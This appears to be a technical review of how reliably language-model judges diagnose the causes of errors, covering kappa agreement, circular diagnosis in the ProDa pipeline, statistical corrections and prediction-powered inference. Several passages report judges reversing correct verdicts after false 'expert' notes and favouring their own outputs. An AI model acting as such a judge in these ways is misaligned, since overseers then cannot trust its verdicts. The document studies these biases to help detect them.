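*Agreement Is Not Validity* (Cohn, Fonteles and colleagues, 2026) made a more careful comparison, although the mistakes came from school pupils rather than language models. Three judges read transcripts of online mathematics tutoring and chose a label for why the pupil had answered wrongly. A "conceptual gap" meant that the pupil's reasoning showed a wrong idea, such as believing that zero times a number equals that number. A "procedural slip" meant that the pupil used the right method but carried it out incorrectly. Other labels covered choosing the wrong operation, using numbers from another problem, and expressing uncertainty. The last label, "not applicable", was for transcripts with too little information for a diagnosis.

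The researchers refined the definitions and the prompt on 330 mistakes over about ten rounds, testing each revision on cases they had not used to make it. Two researchers then independently labelled 100 other mistakes. Although they had already labelled more than 500 instances between them, they disagreed on 29, which they settled in about 90 minutes without seeing the judges' labels. The final set contained 45 conceptual gaps, 21 cases with no diagnosis, 14 cases of uncertainty, 8 that used another problem's numbers, 6 procedural slips and 6 wrong operations. The researchers had deliberately included more of the categories that were hard to tell apart, so these counts don't measure how common each mistake is among pupils.

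Each judge received the full definitions, 17 worked examples and the dialogue up to the mistake. It labelled every case three times, and the majority label counted.

| Comparison | Kappa |
|---|---|
| The two researchers, before adjudication | 0.588 |
| GPT-5.6 Terra and the settled labels | 0.524 |
| Claude Opus 5 and the settled labels | 0.559 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash and the settled labels | 0.597 |
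| Pairs of judges | 0.755–0.781 |
| Majority vote of the judges and the settled labels | 0.568 |

With only 100 cases, the differences between the three judges may be due to chance. The gap between their agreement with each other and their agreement with people is much larger. More reasoning didn't close that gap, since Gemini 3.6 Flash reached only 0.594 agreement with people at its highest reasoning setting.

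The judges' most common wrong answer was "conceptual gap" whenever the correct label was something else. They labelled 61% of procedural slips as conceptual gaps and only 22% correctly, although the sample contained just six slips. As in the memory study, the judges overused the label that was already the most common.

The judges also withheld a diagnosis less often than people did, choosing "not applicable" for only 9 or 10 of the 100 cases each, compared with 21 for people. In one case that people marked "not applicable", the pupil correctly stated two division facts before the response became unclear, so the transcript didn't contain the final answer. All three judges diagnosed a conceptual gap.

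ProDa's prompt has no "cannot tell" label, and these results suggest that adding one would not be enough. A developer would also need to check whether the judge uses it about as often as people do. The results don't show which label ProDa's judge overuses, because that judge diagnoses models rather than pupils and chooses between different labels.

### As good as a second person?

Researchers often call a judge reliable if it agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. In *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026), a judge checked submissions for memorization. Its kappa with the combined labels of five experts was 0.77, while pairs of experts had kappas between 0.62 and 0.88. When Huang and colleagues validated their scoring judge, its kappa with two annotators averaged 0.63, compared with 0.64 between the annotators. *Judge's Verdict* (2025)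 applied a similar standard to 54 judges. Pairs of people had an average kappa of 0.80, and 27 judges reached the top tier.

*Judge's Verdict* also shows why correlation is a poor substitute for kappa. A judge that always scored one point too low would correlate perfectly with human scores but never match them. Of the 54 judges, 36 had a correlation of at least 0.80 with human scores, but nine of those did not reach the top tier once the researchers used kappa.

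The three judges of pupils' mistakes would pass by this standard, because their kappas with people were close to the researchers' 0.588. But the comparison favours the judges, because their kappas measure agreement with the settled labels, while the researchers' kappa measures agreement between two individual opinions. If every dispute ended in favour of one of the two researchers, they matched the settled labels on an average of 85 or 86 of the 100 cases. The judges' kappas correspond to roughly 70 matches, assuming similar chance agreement. This second comparison favours the researchers, because the settled labels came from their own opinions. A fair comparison would need a third person who took no part in settling the labels.

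Similar kappas can also come from different kinds of disagreement. Two people might disagree in both directions, so their totals for each label are about the same. The judges instead shifted cases towards "conceptual gap", which distorts the totals. A developer can detect this shift only by comparing the results label by label.

### Why a majority vote did not help

A majority vote among several judges can improve accuracy if they make different mistakes. Suppose three judges each choose between two labels, are right 70% of the time and err independently. Their majority vote would be right about 78% of the time. If all three made the same mistakes, it would be right only 70% of the time.

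The judges of pupils' mistakes were much closer to the second case. If two judges are each right 70% of the time and err independently, both are right on 49% of cases and both are wrong on 9%, so they can agree on at most 58%. Raw agreement is never lower than kappa, so judges with kappas above 0.75 must have agreed on more than 75% of cases. Some shared errors could come from transcripts that were hard to interpret, but the repeated choice of "conceptual gap" suggests a common bias. Cohn and colleagues had chosen models from three companies to make shared errors less likely, but the vote still did no better than the best single judge.

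A majority vote can also fail to beat the best judge when the judges disagree more. In *Using LLM-as-a-Judge/Jury to Advance Scalable, Clinically-Validated Safety Evaluations of Model Responses* (2026), three judges assessed how safely models responded to users showing signs of psychosis. Their kappas with the human consensus were 0.56, 0.68 and 0.75, and their majority vote had a kappa of 0.74. The vote was better than two of the judges, so it helps a developer who doesn't know which judge is best. But comparing the judges with people and using the best one would have worked as well.

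High agreement among judges doesn't show that their diagnoses are right, because the judges may share a bias. When they disagree, at least one must be wrong if each error has a single correct label, so people can check those cases first. They should also check a random sample of the unanimous cases, where a shared bias would appear.

### What disagreement between people shows

If trained annotators often disagree about an error's cause, the labels may be too vague. Yadav and colleagues started with four loosely defined labels for reasoning, and their annotators struggled to tell concise reasoning from reasoning that skipped steps. A second version with ten categories was more structured, but some categories overlapped. The researchers then defined exactly what counted as a reasoning step and cut the list to seven. Agreement between annotators rose substantially over the three versions.

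Better definitions don't help when the evidence is missing. Cohn and colleagues revised their definitions over about ten rounds, and the two researchers still disagreed on 29% of cases. A transcript leaves out the pupil's tone of voice, written work and screen, so more than one diagnosis may fit. The researchers suggest allowing several labels for one mistake and recording uncertainty, because requiring a single label may imply a clearer distinction than the evidence supports.

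Annotators' written reasons help distinguish these problems. Suppose a model answers the Eiffel Tower question with "No, Chaplin was born first" and gives no dates. If one annotator calls this a knowledge gap because the conclusion is false, and the other calls it a composition failure because the model compared two events wrongly, they are applying the definitions differently, and a clearer rule would fix that. If both say they can't tell whether the model knew the dates, the evidence is insufficient, and discussing the case won't reveal the cause.

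A developer diagnosing a language model has an advantage over researchers working from old tutoring transcripts, because the model is usually still available for component and supplied-piece tests. If only some errors can be tested, disputed ones are a good choice, but a few undisputed ones should go through the same tests. Wang and colleagues' retests showed that two people's agreement on a label can be poor evidence of the cause.

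## Checking for circular and self-serving diagnosis

People who label errors using the judge's own prompt inherit any flaw in it, so even a high kappa can't rule out a circular or self-serving diagnosis. A diagnosis is circular when its evidence already contains the conclusion, and self-serving when the judge, or whoever runs it, gains from one verdict rather than another. Such a label may still be correct, but the developer would probably have received the same label if it were wrong.

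### Three forms of circularity

Suppose a judge labels a model as unable to reason in several steps because the model got a multi-step question wrong. That label is based on the type of question, so a model that lacked the first fact it needed would receive it too.

ProDa's design makes it easy for the judge to infer the type of error from the question alone. The instructions for writing the benchmark questions call for deep reasoning and rule out simple recall, and the judge's prompt lists failure in multi-step reasoning as a sign of a capability deficit, ProDa's name for a composition failure. Nearly any error on such a benchmark fits that description. In the example report, 67% of the labelled errors are capability deficits. That share may be right, but a judge could have reached it by looking only at the questions.

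A label can also be circular because its definition relies on the same knowledge structure that produced the question. ProDa's formal definitions compare the question's chain with the training data. But the chain, the training data and the reference answer all come from one extraction, so a mistake there affects all three.

Suppose the extracting model misreads a passage and records that builders finished the Eiffel Tower on 15 May 1889, so the reference answer to the question about Chaplin becomes "no". The diagnosed model correctly answers "yes", the grader marks it wrong, and the judge labels the error a concept gap. ProDa then generates training data that teach the model the wrong date. The retrained model scores higher on the benchmark because it has learned the mistake, and the higher score seems to confirm the diagnosis.

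The third form appears when a judge works backwards from a given answer, as in ProDa, where the judge's prompt includes the correct answer and the judge has to explain why the model answered incorrectly. In one published case, the model had to explain why cells lose their excitability when blood potassium is too high. It recognised the signs on an electrocardiogram but left out the mechanism, in which sodium channels stay inactivated. The judge diagnosed a concept gap about sodium inactivation. The only evidence for that gap is the omission it is supposed to explain. A model that knew how sodium channels work, but failed to connect this to high potassium, could have made the same omission.

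Any diagnosis has to reason from an error back to its cause. It becomes circular only if nobody tests the cause separately.

### ProDa's overlapping roles

A single pipeline extracts the knowledge, writes the questions, reference answers and training data, diagnoses the errors and generates the repairs. It generates more data whether it labels an error a knowledge gap or a composition failure. For every diagnosed error, ProDa's instructions call for 20 new training items: 12 open-ended questions, six multiple-choice questions and two true-or-false statements. The 4,602 labelled errors would yield about 92,000 items, more than half of the 160,000 in the next training set. That set therefore draws on errors made on the benchmark.

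Without a label for benchmark artefacts, the judge can never report that the benchmark, rather than the model, needs fixing. The diagnosis is then self-serving, because every verdict supports making more of what the pipeline produces. This can distort the results even if nobody intends it.

The repair instructions make a wrong reference answer more harmful. For a concept gap, they require at least two questions that explicitly correct the error, for example by asking why the model's answer is incorrect, and they don't allow hedging. If 5% of the labelled errors came from wrong reference answers, ProDa would generate about 4,600 items in support of those wrong answers.

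### What the shared structure and outside benchmarks can confirm

Pan and colleagues consider the shared structure the main strength of their method because developers can use the shared IDs to trace a failed question to the training items that cover its relations. A developer who used an unrelated benchmark might learn that the model is weak in optics, but not which training data to examine.

ProDa's structure also offers a way to avoid this circularity, because it stores each relation with a short quotation from the source text. Someone who traced the wrong completion date back to its quotation could see that the passage gave 15 May as the opening date. But tracing an error to a relation shows only what the question was about, not that the model lacked that relation.

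Pan and colleagues compared how their benchmark ranks models with how 11 outside benchmarks rank them, to address the worry that theirs merely rewards familiarity with their own extraction. The rank correlation averaged 0.847, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. It was 0.943 for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and 0.905 for MMLU-Pro. A benchmark with mostly defective questions would probably not match the others this well.

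The correlation is no evidence that the labels are correct, because it uses only the models' scores. It would still be 0.847 if all 4,602 labels were replaced with random ones. It is also no evidence that individual questions are sound. If a tenth of the reference answers were wrong, every model would lose points on those questions and the order might hardly change. We should also expect some agreement when the models range from small open ones to the strongest commercial ones, since the strongest do better on most benchmarks.

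GPT-5.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Gemini 3 Flash come from three developers, yet their published scores are nearly the same (76.8%, 76.7% and 76.6%). Wrong reference answers could limit strong models to similar scores, but so could hard questions. A developer could start with the questions that all three models missed. Where the models chose the same option, a person should check the reference answer.

### Predicting the answer from surface features

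A judge can also do well on a diagnosis test without diagnosing anything. *Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) examines three benchmarks in which a judge must identify the step or agent that caused a failure. An agent here is a language model that works through a task in steps, for instance by searching files or running code.

One of the benchmarks plants an error at a known step. In 311 runs of an agent playing a text game, GPT-4.1 was given the whole run and found the planted error 58.8% of the time. A simple word-based classifier that scored each step in isolation found it every time. A rule that picked the last step containing any written reasoning, whatever the words were, was right in 310 runs, because the planting process had left no written reasoning after the error.

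Such a cue is harmless if judges ignore it. To test whether judges relied on where the reasoning stopped, Xu and Gao added plausible reasoning after the error, which moved the stopping point but not the error. GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 5, which had no training on the benchmark, lost 4 and 9 percentage points. Judges fine-tuned on the benchmark's own labels fell by 31 to 99 points from scores of 99.7–100%, which shows that those scores had depended on the cue.

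The scoring method can also hide a weak judge. On another benchmark, a rule that marked every agent as faulty scored 49.2% on a measure that gives partial credit, close to GPT-4.1's 50.0%. When the answer had to name exactly the faulty agents, the rule scored 1.5% and GPT-4.1 scored 20.7%.

The result for prompted judges is encouraging for ProDa, whose judge is also a prompted language model. However, those judges read a full run, in which one step could contradict another. ProDa's judge has much less evidence to check a misleading cue in the question's wording against. The audit also covers where a failure occurred, not why, so it offers a method for testing causal labels but does not estimate their accuracy.

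### When the prompt already contains a verdict

*Grounded but Not Immune* (Brown, Pahwa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether judges that gather their own evidence resist a misleading hint. The judges could run code, query databases and inspect files before deciding whether an agent had completed its task. Each judged a task three times without a hint. The researchers then added a false note saying that a domain expert had reached the opposite verdict, and had the judge evaluate the task again. Across four judges and five datasets, judges reversed up to 40% of their correct verdicts after the note was added.

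In one case, an agent had to copy 200 customer records into a database. Without the note, the judge confirmed the 200 records and passed the agent with a confidence of 0.99. With the note, it confirmed the same records and wrote that the evidence strongly indicated success, but failed the agent, writing, "I defer to the expert's judgment with moderate confidence." This pattern accounted for 67–75% of the harmful reversals by the two Claude judges. They also reversed themselves more often when they investigated for longer.

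A related experiment comes closer to diagnosis. Claude Sonnet 4.6 read failed runs and marked each of seven or nine kinds of error, such as misinterpreting the result of a database query, as present or absent. It marked more of them as present when a note asserted that they were, while a note asking it to check for them had much less effect. The assertion had the most effect when it came from a domain expert and used the word "definitely". The experiment shows that a suggestion can change a judge's diagnosis, but Brown and colleagues had no correct labels for the kinds of error, so it doesn't show how often the new diagnosis was wrong.

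ProDa's instruction to analyse why the model answered incorrectly also presents the error as certain. This pushes the judge towards marking the answer wrong, and on four of the five datasets false notes of failure overturned more correct verdicts than false notes of success did. The 40% figure doesn't apply to ProDa, because its judge has no tools and its reference answers are usually evidence rather than empty hints. But the wording gives the judge one more reason to accept a defective reference.

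The same risk arises when a cheap model labels the errors first and a stronger model reviews them. A note attributed to an earlier language-model judge had a substantial effect, though the smallest of any source. The developer should hide the first labels from the reviewer.

A one-line instruction not to defer to earlier verdicts reduced the share of correct verdicts that the note overturned from 18% to 5%, but it also reduced the share of wrong verdicts that the note corrected from 30% to 12%. Making the judge cite evidence for each requirement barely helped, as the note still overturned 16% of correct verdicts.

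### Judges that assess their own models

A judge may also favour its own text, which researchers call self-preference. The best-known early evidence is from 2024, when Panickssery and colleagues tested judges on news summaries. They found that self-preference was correlated with a model's ability to recognise its own text, according to *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues, 2026). But a judge may prefer its own summary because that summary is better.

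Later studies tried to control for quality. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) compared the score a judge gives its own response with a separate estimate of that response's quality. *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?* (2025) used questions with checkable answers and found that much of the self-preference of capable models was legitimate. But when stronger models answered wrongly, they were more biased towards their own answers than weaker models were.

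Roytburg and colleagues added another control because a judge that can't solve a problem may be unsure which answer is better and pick its own wrong answer by chance. They replaced the judge's wrong answer with another model's wrong answer to the same question and measured how much more the judge favoured its own. Across 37,448 comparisons, this control removed 89.6% of the self-preference that earlier methods had measured.

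The remaining self-preference varied widely. On the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU, Qwen2.5-72B favoured its own wrong answers over other models' wrong answers by 19 percentage points, while for Llama-3.1-8B the difference was close to zero. When the researchers repeated the 2024 experiments on news summaries, GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 Turbo favoured their own inferior summaries 18 to 23 points less than other models' inferior ones.

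A model's rating of a text can change with the stated author, even if the text stays the same. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 raised its average score by 0.275 for text labelled as its own and hardly changed it for text labelled as another model's. In *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations* (2025), the preference score for Claude's text fell from 60% when it was labelled correctly to 18% when it was labelled "Gemini".

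Favouritism can extend to related models. *Preference Leakage* (2025) measured how much judges favoured models trained on data from a related source. The bias averaged 23.6% when the judge itself had written the data, 8.9% when another model in the same series had, and 2.8% when the writer came from a different series in the same family. A ProDa user who had one model both write the training data and judge the results would create the closest of these relationships. A related judge may also share the diagnosed model's knowledge gaps, as *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns, and so fail to recognise its errors.

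These studies of self-preference measure votes and scores, not whether a judge assigns different causes to its own errors. A judge could score its own wrong answers fairly and still attribute them to a missing fact when it would attribute another model's errors to bad reasoning. *Talent or Luck?* (2025) examined how language models explain people's successes and failures, and found that the choice between causes such as ability, effort, luck and difficulty varied with the person's gender and nationality. That is a reason to test for such a bias in error diagnosis, but because the study concerns people, it doesn't provide an estimate of the bias's size.

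The risk that ProDa's judge recognises its own work is probably minor, because the prompt doesn't name the diagnosed model and a few option letters reveal almost nothing about which model wrote them. The risk is greater for judges that read reasoning traces.

### Checks and expected results

A developer can test for these problems without knowing the true cause of every error:

| Check | Result if the diagnosis is sound | Warning sign |
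|---|---|---|
| Hide the question type, then the model's answer | Hiding the type changes few labels, and hiding the answer changes many | The labels stay the same without the answer |
| Change the stated name of the diagnosed model | Labels change no more often than when the judge repeats the task under one name | One label becomes more common under a particular name |
| Use a judge from another developer | Both judges give each label about equally often | One judge gives a label much more often |
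| Insert errors of known cause | The judge names the inserted cause and finds no fault in correct answers | The judge notices the error but gives another cause |
| Add a "defective question" label | The judge uses it for most questions with a deliberately wrong reference answer and for few others | The judge never uses it, or uses it for a large share of sound questions |

One way to check whether the diagnosis depends on the model's answer is to hide that answer and ask the judge to guess the label from the question alone. Always guessing "capability deficit" would match 67% of the labels in the example report. If the judge's guesses matched 95%, the model's answers would have had almost no influence on the diagnosis. Deleting ProDa's question-type field would be a less informative test, because the field records the answer format, which is the same for 4,787 of the 4,804 errors, and the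 signs of a multi-step problem would still be in the question's text.

The question can legitimately influence the label, because questions with more steps probably cause more composition failures. A stricter test therefore keeps the question the same and changes the error. For the Eiffel Tower question, one trace could wrongly give 15 May as the completion date but compare the dates correctly, while another could give both dates correctly but put them in the wrong order. The judge should label the first a knowledge gap and the second a composition failure. If it gives both the same label, it is not responding to the error.

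To test whether the name of the model being diagnosed affects a judge's labels, the developer can change the name in the prompt and count how many labels change. Some labels may change even when the prompt stays the same, so the developer should measure that rate first. Suppose 6% of labels change when the judge labels the same 500 errors twice. If 7% change when the name is swapped, the name probably has little effect. If 15% change, mostly in one direction, the developer should remove names from the prompt.

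**Using another developer's judge.** The overall agreement rate between two judges can hide large differences between labels. In *Silent Failures in Quantized LLM Reasoning* (2026), a second judge agreed with the first on 71.3% of 600 outputs. Agreement was above 80% for failures with an obvious form, but 8% for needless extra computation after a correct result and 0% for a single early error that spreads through the later steps. Two people had applied the same labels with a kappa of 0.906, so the definitions were clear enough for people to use consistently.

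Stable rankings are less informative. *Rethinking Failure Attribution in Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) had three judges from OpenAI and Anthropic grade models' explanations of failures, and the judges ranked the models very similarly. The judges could still have disagreed about many individual explanations. Even close agreement may come from a shared bias, as the judges of pupils' mistakes showed.

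Asking a language model to insert errors of known cause is unreliable. Yang and Li (2026), in *Taxonomy-Targeted Error Generation for Quantitative Reasoning*, asked GPT-5 for 100 wrong solutions, each with one of five causes. The researchers judged that 18% did not have the requested cause, while GPT-5's own check found only 8%. In their main experiment, knowledge gaps were the hardest cause to produce, with success rates between 0% and 35%. In many attempts the model wrote only that it was unsure, which the researchers did not accept as a concrete wrong answer.

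Real errors with a controlled cause are safer. Yu and colleagues asked about events that happened after the models' training data ended, so the models had genuine knowledge gaps. For composition failures, a developer can use questions that a model repeatedly gets wrong even when the prompt contains every needed fact, and then hide those facts from the judge.

The judge should get credit only for identifying the right cause of an error. *Conditional Accuracy Profiles* (2026) counts an explanation as correct only if it identifies the specific planted error, so a general remark that one answer is more accurate is not enough. *What Do LLM Judges Actually Verify?* (2026) applies a similar rule to answers that cite outdated documents, where a judge that flags the right document for the wrong reason does not count as having caught the fault. The study also includes correct answers, to detect judges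 that report faults where there are none.

Xu and Gao's audit suggests that, before using the inserted errors, the developer should check whether a simple word-based classifier can tell their causes apart. If it can, the judge may be able to do so without any diagnosis. The report should also list results on inserted errors separately, because on one of the audited benchmarks, a classifier that saw one step at a time located 66% of inserted errors but only 20% of natural ones.

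The developer can add a "defective question" label to the judge's options. To test it, they can take 50 questions with carefully checked reference answers, replace each reference with a wrong option, and present the correct answer as the model's error. ProDa's current judge would have to diagnose a fault in the model all 50 times. With the new label, a good judge should identify most of the altered questions. The prompt should also stop asserting that the model was wrong, and could instead state that the model's answer differs from the reference and ask which is at fault.

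The new label gives the diagnosed model's developer the opposite incentive, to blame errors on the benchmark. Even an impartial judge would flag many sound questions. If 240 of ProDa's 4,804 errors came from defective questions, and the judge identified 80% of those but also flagged 5% of the rest, it would flag 192 defective questions and 228 sound ones. The developer should therefore have people check all 420 before removing any from the benchmark.

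## Correcting the reported shares for the judge's mistakes

Even after people remove the defective questions, the counts still include the judge's mistakes, which rarely cancel out. In the memory study by Yuan and colleagues, for example, the judge wrongly counted 16 cases as retrieval failures and missed 7 real ones, so its total was 9 too high.

A raw count of labels is therefore a biased estimate. Running the same judge on more errors makes the estimate more precise but doesn't remove the bias.

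The direction of the bias depends on how common each cause is. Suppose a judge correctly labels 90% of knowledge gaps and 90% of composition failures. If 100 of 1,000 errors are knowledge gaps, it finds 90 of them and mislabels 90 of the 900 composition failures, so it reports 180 knowledge gaps. If 500 are knowledge gaps, the two kinds of mistake cancel and it reports 500. If 900 are knowledge gaps, it reports 820.

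### The correction for two labels

Let p be the true share of knowledge gaps, s the fraction of true knowledge gaps that the judge recognises, and t the fraction of true composition failures that it recognises. The knowledge share the judge reports, q, combines the gaps it recognises with the composition failures it mislabels:

q = s × p + (1 − t) × (1 − p)

Collecting the terms in p gives q = (s + t − 1) × p + (1 − t). Solving for p gives the correction:

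p = (q + t − 1) / (s + t − 1)

For the judge that reported 180 knowledge gaps in 1,000 errors, this gives (0.18 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.80 = 0.10, the true share.

Rogan and Gladen published this formula in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) applies it to language models that mark answers right or wrong, but the formula works for any two labels.

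A developer can estimate s and t by comparing the judge's labels with human reference labels or component tests on a sample of errors. If the sample contains equal numbers from each of the judge's labels, the developer must weight it first. The corrected share estimates the share that the same people or tests would have found across all the errors, so it still includes the effect of any systematic mistakes in their results.

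### ProDa's 33% under two hypothetical judges

ProDa's judge labelled 1,509 of 4,602 errors (32.8%) as knowledge gaps. Nobody has published s and t for this judge, so the values in the table are hypothetical.

| | Judge overuses "knowledge gap" | Judge underuses "knowledge gap" |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge gaps recognised (s) | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Composition failures recognised (t) | 0.75 | 0.90 |
| Calculation | (0.328 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.55 | (0.328 + 0.90 − 1) / 0.55 |
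| Corrected share | 14% | 41% |
| Knowledge gaps among 4,602 errors | 652 | 1,907 |

ProDa's published count of 1,509 knowledge gaps could have come from a judge that overuses that label or from one that underuses it. In the first case, about 988 of the 1,509 are really composition failures. In the second, the judge missed about 667 knowledge gaps.

The 202 errors without a label add a smaller uncertainty. Knowledge gaps would make up 31–36% of all 4,804 errors before correction, 14–18% after correction for the judge that overuses the knowledge-gap label, and 40–44% for the one that underuses it. The low end of each range assumes that none of the unlabelled errors are knowledge gaps, and the high end assumes that all of them are. These calculations also assume that every error has one of the two causes, so a developer should remove artefacts first.

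The published count rules out some error rates. If the judge does better than chance, its reported share must lie between 1 − t and s. A judge that reports 33% must therefore recognise at least 67% of composition failures. If a developer's human sample gave t = 0.60, the formula would return a negative share. This might happen because the sample is too small, or because the judge behaves differently on the sampled errors than on the rest.

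### When the judge is close to guessing

If s + t = 1, the judge is equally likely to label an error a knowledge gap whatever its true cause, so the judge's count contains no information about the true share, and the formula divides by zero. When s + t is only slightly above 1, small mistakes in estimating s or t produce large changes in the corrected share.

Suppose ProDa's judge recognised only 40% of knowledge gaps and 70% of composition failures (t = 0.70). The corrected share of knowledge gaps would be 28%, but it would fall to 10% if t were 0.68 and rise to 40% if t were 0.72. No realistic sample of human-checked errors could measure t precisely enough to choose between these results.

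Statisticians call s + t − 1 Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one that guesses. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) recommends reporting J before any corrected figure and making weaker claims when J is low.

### Uncertainty from the human sample

A 95% confidence interval for the corrected share has to include the uncertainty in s and t. Lee and colleagues calculate the variance approximately as follows:

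variance = [q(1 − q)/n + p² × s(1 − s)/m₁ + (1 − p)² × t(1 − t)/m₂] / (s + t − 1)²

Here n is the number of errors the judge labelled, and m₁ and m₂ are the numbers of true knowledge gaps and true composition failures in the human sample. The interval is p plus or minus 1.96 times the square root of the variance. Lee and colleagues also make small adjustments for limited samples, but these hardly change the results in the examples here.

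Suppose people check the hypothetical judge that overuses "knowledge gap" by labeling 200 randomly chosen errors, of which 28 are knowledge gaps. If the developer treated s and t as exact, the interval for the corrected share of knowledge gaps would be 12–17%. Including the uncertainty in the human sample widens it to 3–25%. Most of the extra width comes from uncertainty in t, because composition failures are more common and the judge's mistakes on them affect the count most.

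Lee and colleagues give an example in which about 200 human labels are enough for an interval less than 10 percentage points wide. But the corrected share in that example is zero, and a share can't be negative, so the interval has no lower half. In the ProDa example, an interval that narrow would take about 1,200 labels.

### Prediction-powered inference

The correction formula wastes information in the human sample because it uses the sample only to estimate s and t. The people who labeled the sample found that 14% of its errors were knowledge gaps, which is itself an estimate of the true share.

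The method in *Prediction-Powered Inference* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2023) uses that information. It subtracts the average prediction error in the labelled sample, called the rectifier, from the average prediction over the full dataset. In the ProDa example, the judge would label about 66 of the 200 sampled errors as knowledge gaps, while people find 28. The rectifier is 38/200, or 19 percentage points, and subtracting it from the judge's 33% gives 14%. The developer doesn't need to calculate s or t.

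When both samples come from the same kind of errors, this method has a smaller variance than the correction formula in large samples, as Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) prove in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*. But the judge's mistakes can still make it less precise than the human labels alone. Angelopoulos, Duchi and Zrnic (2023), in *PPI++*, address this by adjusting how much weight the predictions receive:

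estimate = human share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in all errors − judge's share in the sample)

Setting λ = 1 gives ordinary prediction-powered inference, and λ = 0 gives the human share alone. PPI++ uses the λ that minimises the variance, so a poor judge gets little weight. Chen and colleagues show that, with two labels, no other standard method is more precise in large samples.

The table applies each method to the two hypothetical judges, with 200 randomly chosen human labels and 4,602 labels from the judge.

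| Method | Judge overuses "knowledge gap" (true share 14%) | Judge underuses it (true share 41%) |
|---|---|---|
| Raw count | 31–34% | 31–34% |
| Correction formula | 3–25% | 31–51% |
| Prediction-powered inference | 8–21% | 35–48% |
| Human labels alone | 9–19% | 35–48% |
| PPI++ | 10–19% | 36–47% |

The raw count has the narrowest interval, but that interval misses the true share in both cases. With the judge that overuses the label, the 200 human labels alone give a narrower interval than either the correction formula or ordinary prediction-powered inference. Adding 4,602 of this judge's labels with PPI++ narrows the interval by less than one percentage point.

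The correction formula gives a more precise estimate than the human labels it relies on only if the judge is quite accurate. Under a condition derived by Lee and colleagues, a judge that recognises both causes equally well must recognise at least 85% of each when the true share is 50%, and 89% when it is 20%. They tested seven judges on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two chatbot answers, and none met the condition. GPT-4.1-mini did meet it on another benchmark, AlpacaEval. A developer who only wants the overall share may therefore do better to have people label a random sample and leave out the judge, though the judge remains useful for labelling individual errors.

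### Reusing an earlier human sample

The correction formula has an advantage over subtracting the rectifier when the human labels come from an earlier set of errors. Suppose a developer retrains the model and the true share of knowledge gaps rises from 14% to 40%. The judge that overuses the label would report 47%. Subtracting the old rectifier of 19 points would give 28%, while the correction formula would give (0.47 + 0.75 − 1) / 0.55 = 40%.

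Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations where the human sample and the new data had different true shares. Of the methods they tested, only the correction formula remained unbiased. But the formula requires s and t to stay the same, and Lee and colleagues warn that the length or style of responses can change how often a judge makes mistakes. Retraining can also leave errors that are harder to diagnose. The developer should therefore have people label at least a small new sample to check the old rates.

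### Comparing two models

A judge that makes mistakes at different rates on two models can report a difference between them that doesn't exist. Suppose knowledge gaps cause 30% of the errors of both Model A and Model B, and the judge labels 80% of these correctly for each model. It correctly labels 90% of A's composition failures but only 75% of B's, perhaps because B's written reasoning is less clear. The judge would then attribute 31% of A's errors and 41.5% of B's to knowledge gaps.

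It can also hide a real difference. With the same error rates, true shares of 40% for A and 24% for B would both appear as 38%.

Applying the judge's error rates on A to both models can make the comparison worse. In the example where both true shares are 30%, the formula would correctly give 30% for A but 45% for B, so the false difference would grow from 10.5 to 15 points. The formula divides this difference by s + t − 1, so it grows more when the judge is weak.

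Fiedler found this problem in real data by comparing Gemma 3 12B with Qwen 2.5 7B on MMLU-Pro. The judge, Mistral Large, marked answers right or wrong instead of naming the causes of errors, but the same statistics apply. The table gives Gemma's accuracy minus Qwen's in percentage points, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Method | Biology | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|
| True difference | +4.8 | +0.3 |
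| Raw judge scores | −12.7 (−17.3 to −7.9) | −4.6 (−7.8 to −1.6) |
| Correction formula, shared error rates | −33.0 (−49.3 to −19.4) | −8.9 (−15.6 to −3.0) |
| Correction formula, separate error rates | −0.2 (−63.5 to +52.8) | −3.7 (−17.6 to +8.1) |
| PPI++, separate samples | +14.9 (+5.9 to +23.7) | −0.9 (−8.4 to +5.9) |

In biology, Gemma was more accurate than Qwen, but the raw scores put Qwen clearly ahead. Correcting them with shared error rates more than doubled this false lead. J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's, which was a clear warning. PPI++ correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated the difference.

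In mathematics, J was 0.40 and 0.52, a difference that could have been due to chance. Even so, the shared correction put Qwen ahead when the models were almost equal. A developer comparing two models therefore needs a human sample for each, even if the judge's error rates look similar. The same applies to one model before and after retraining.

### Unclear cases and judge mistakes

All these methods count a disagreement with the human reference label as the judge's mistake. But some of the errors being sorted have no clear cause, and another careful person might have agreed with the judge.

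Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Enhancing LLM-Based Data Annotation with Error Decomposition*, try to separate these possibilities. They gave the model's labelling instructions to two people who had not helped create the reference labels. If the two also often differed from the reference, they attributed part of the model's error rate to the task itself. On four educational tasks, such as classifying teachers' moves in tutoring dialogues, GPT-5 was more accurate than GPT-3.5. The estimated error due to the task differed by less than one percentage point between the models, so nearly all the improvement came from fewer errors specific to the model.

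That stability comes partly from their formula. If the people's error rate is h and the model's is m, the part due to the task is h × m / (h + m). With h at 20%, reducing the model's error rate from 60% to 40% lowers this part only from 15% to 13%. The formula uses overall error rates, so it doesn't account for whether the people and the model differed from the reference on the same items.

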